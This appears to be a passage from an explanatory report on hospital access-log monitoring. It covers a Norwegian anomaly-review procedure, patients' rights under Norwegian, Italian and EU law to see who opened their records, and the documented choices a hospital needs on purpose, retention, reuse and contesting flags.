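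*Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger* (Hovind, 2025), an instruction for a hospital trust in southern Norway, describes routine monitoring. The system analyses all accesses from the past 24 months, along with the employee's job history and the patient's stays. A person then examines the accesses with high scores. If that person also finds an access unusual, the case goes to the employee's clinic, which establishes whether it was lawful. Only the log controller and people with a defined role in log checks or patients' requests have technical access to the log. Employees may ask to see the parts that concern them.

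The order of these steps protects staff, because a manager hears about an access only after a trained reviewer has failed to explain it. The procedure is looser in letting the tool start from a particular patient, employee or part of the hospital, for instance after an inquiry from a patient or a manager. A manager who distrusts an employee could use that route for reasons unrelated to confidentiality, unless the hospital requires a specific suspicion about record access. Hovind describes the procedure but does not report how many accesses reach the clinics or how many prove unlawful, so the Norwegian example shows how to organise the work but gives little evidence that it succeeds.

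### Patients' right to see who opened their record

Patients can check the log themselves if the law lets them see it. In Norway they can view a summary on the national health website, and Helse Fonna's *Copies of patient records log* (2017) describes how patients of that trust can write to request a copy of the log. In Italy patients can ask for the department, date and time of each access, and the hospital must normally answer within 15 days, or 30 in complex cases.

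The GDPR gives people a more limited right to know who has viewed their data. In *Pankki S* (2023), an employee of a Finnish bank who was also its customer asked which colleagues had viewed his customer data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why they had viewed it, but not the names of employees who had acted under the bank's authority and in line with its instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights effectively. Even then, the bank had to take account of the employees' own rights.

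A snooper does not follow the hospital's instructions, so the reason for withholding names seems not to apply to snoopers. But patients usually cannot tell which accesses were snooping before they see the names. A woman who reads "ward nurse, 21:48, care" would not learn that the nurse was her former partner's sister. The woman could argue that she needs the name for that reason, while the nurse could argue that giving her name to every patient exposes her to harassment.

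The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, will give patients free information about each time a health professional opens their data through its access services. For at least three years after each access, patients will be able to see which provider or individual opened the data, when, and what they opened. They may also be able to get automatic notifications. Countries may restrict this right in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would endanger a health professional. The right applies from 26 March 2029 to patient summaries and prescriptions, and two years later to scans, test results and discharge reports.

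These rights can let patients supply facts that a model lacks. A patient can recognise her neighbour's name on the list without the hospital collecting everyone's address. But the rights help only patients who check the list, and mass notifications would prompt questions about many legitimate accesses by laboratory staff and coders whom the patient never met.

### Choices the hospital must record

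The GDPR requires the hospital to be able to show that it complies, so the hospital needs to put its decisions in writing. Here is how a hospital might word five of them.

| Choice | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect accesses that break confidentiality law, and stolen passwords |
| Who sees alerts | Privacy officers; IT security for suspected theft; a manager only when a check of the records leaves doubt |
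| Retention | Log lines for 24 months; scores and dismissed alerts for six months; confirmed cases as long as the disciplinary rules require |
| Reuse | No use for appraisals, attendance, rotas or pay |
| Contesting a flag | Written reasons, a chance to explain with a representative present, and review by someone new |

The ban on reuse needs the most care because the data is tempting to use for other purposes. A ward manager could use the log to find out in minutes which nurses write their notes late. Using the scores that way would violate the stated purpose, weaken the claim that the monitor is only a security tool, and give staff a reason to resist it. The hospital can enforce the ban by logging everyone who opens the monitoring system, including privacy officers, who could also misuse it.

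Anomaly scores need their own time limit because they go out of date faster than the audit log. If a complaint arrives, the hospital can calculate a new score from old log lines, so it has little reason to keep a cleared nurse's score for two years. But if the system is high-risk under the AI Act, the six-month minimum for keeping the system's own logs probably covers the scores, and deleting them after a week could violate the Act. Any labels the hospital keeps for retraining should not include names.

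A person can contest a flag only if she knows what it concerns. Sykehuset i Vestfold's *Håndtering av ulovlig oppslag i journal* (2024), a Norwegian hospital's procedure, lets an employee bring a union representative or another trusted person to a first, exploratory meeting. There she can explain the access before the manager decides whether it was lawful. The manager may not name the patient in the invitation, for the patient's protection, so the employee may arrive without having been able to check her diary. Giving her the date, time and ward beforehand would usually solve this without identifying the patient.

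The hospital should also tell her why the system flagged her, in terms she can answer, such as "no recorded link to this patient". The GDPR entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which should include her scores, and to have inaccurate data corrected. If the rota left out an extra shift she worked, the hospital should correct the rota, record the access as legitimate and tell everyone who received the alert.
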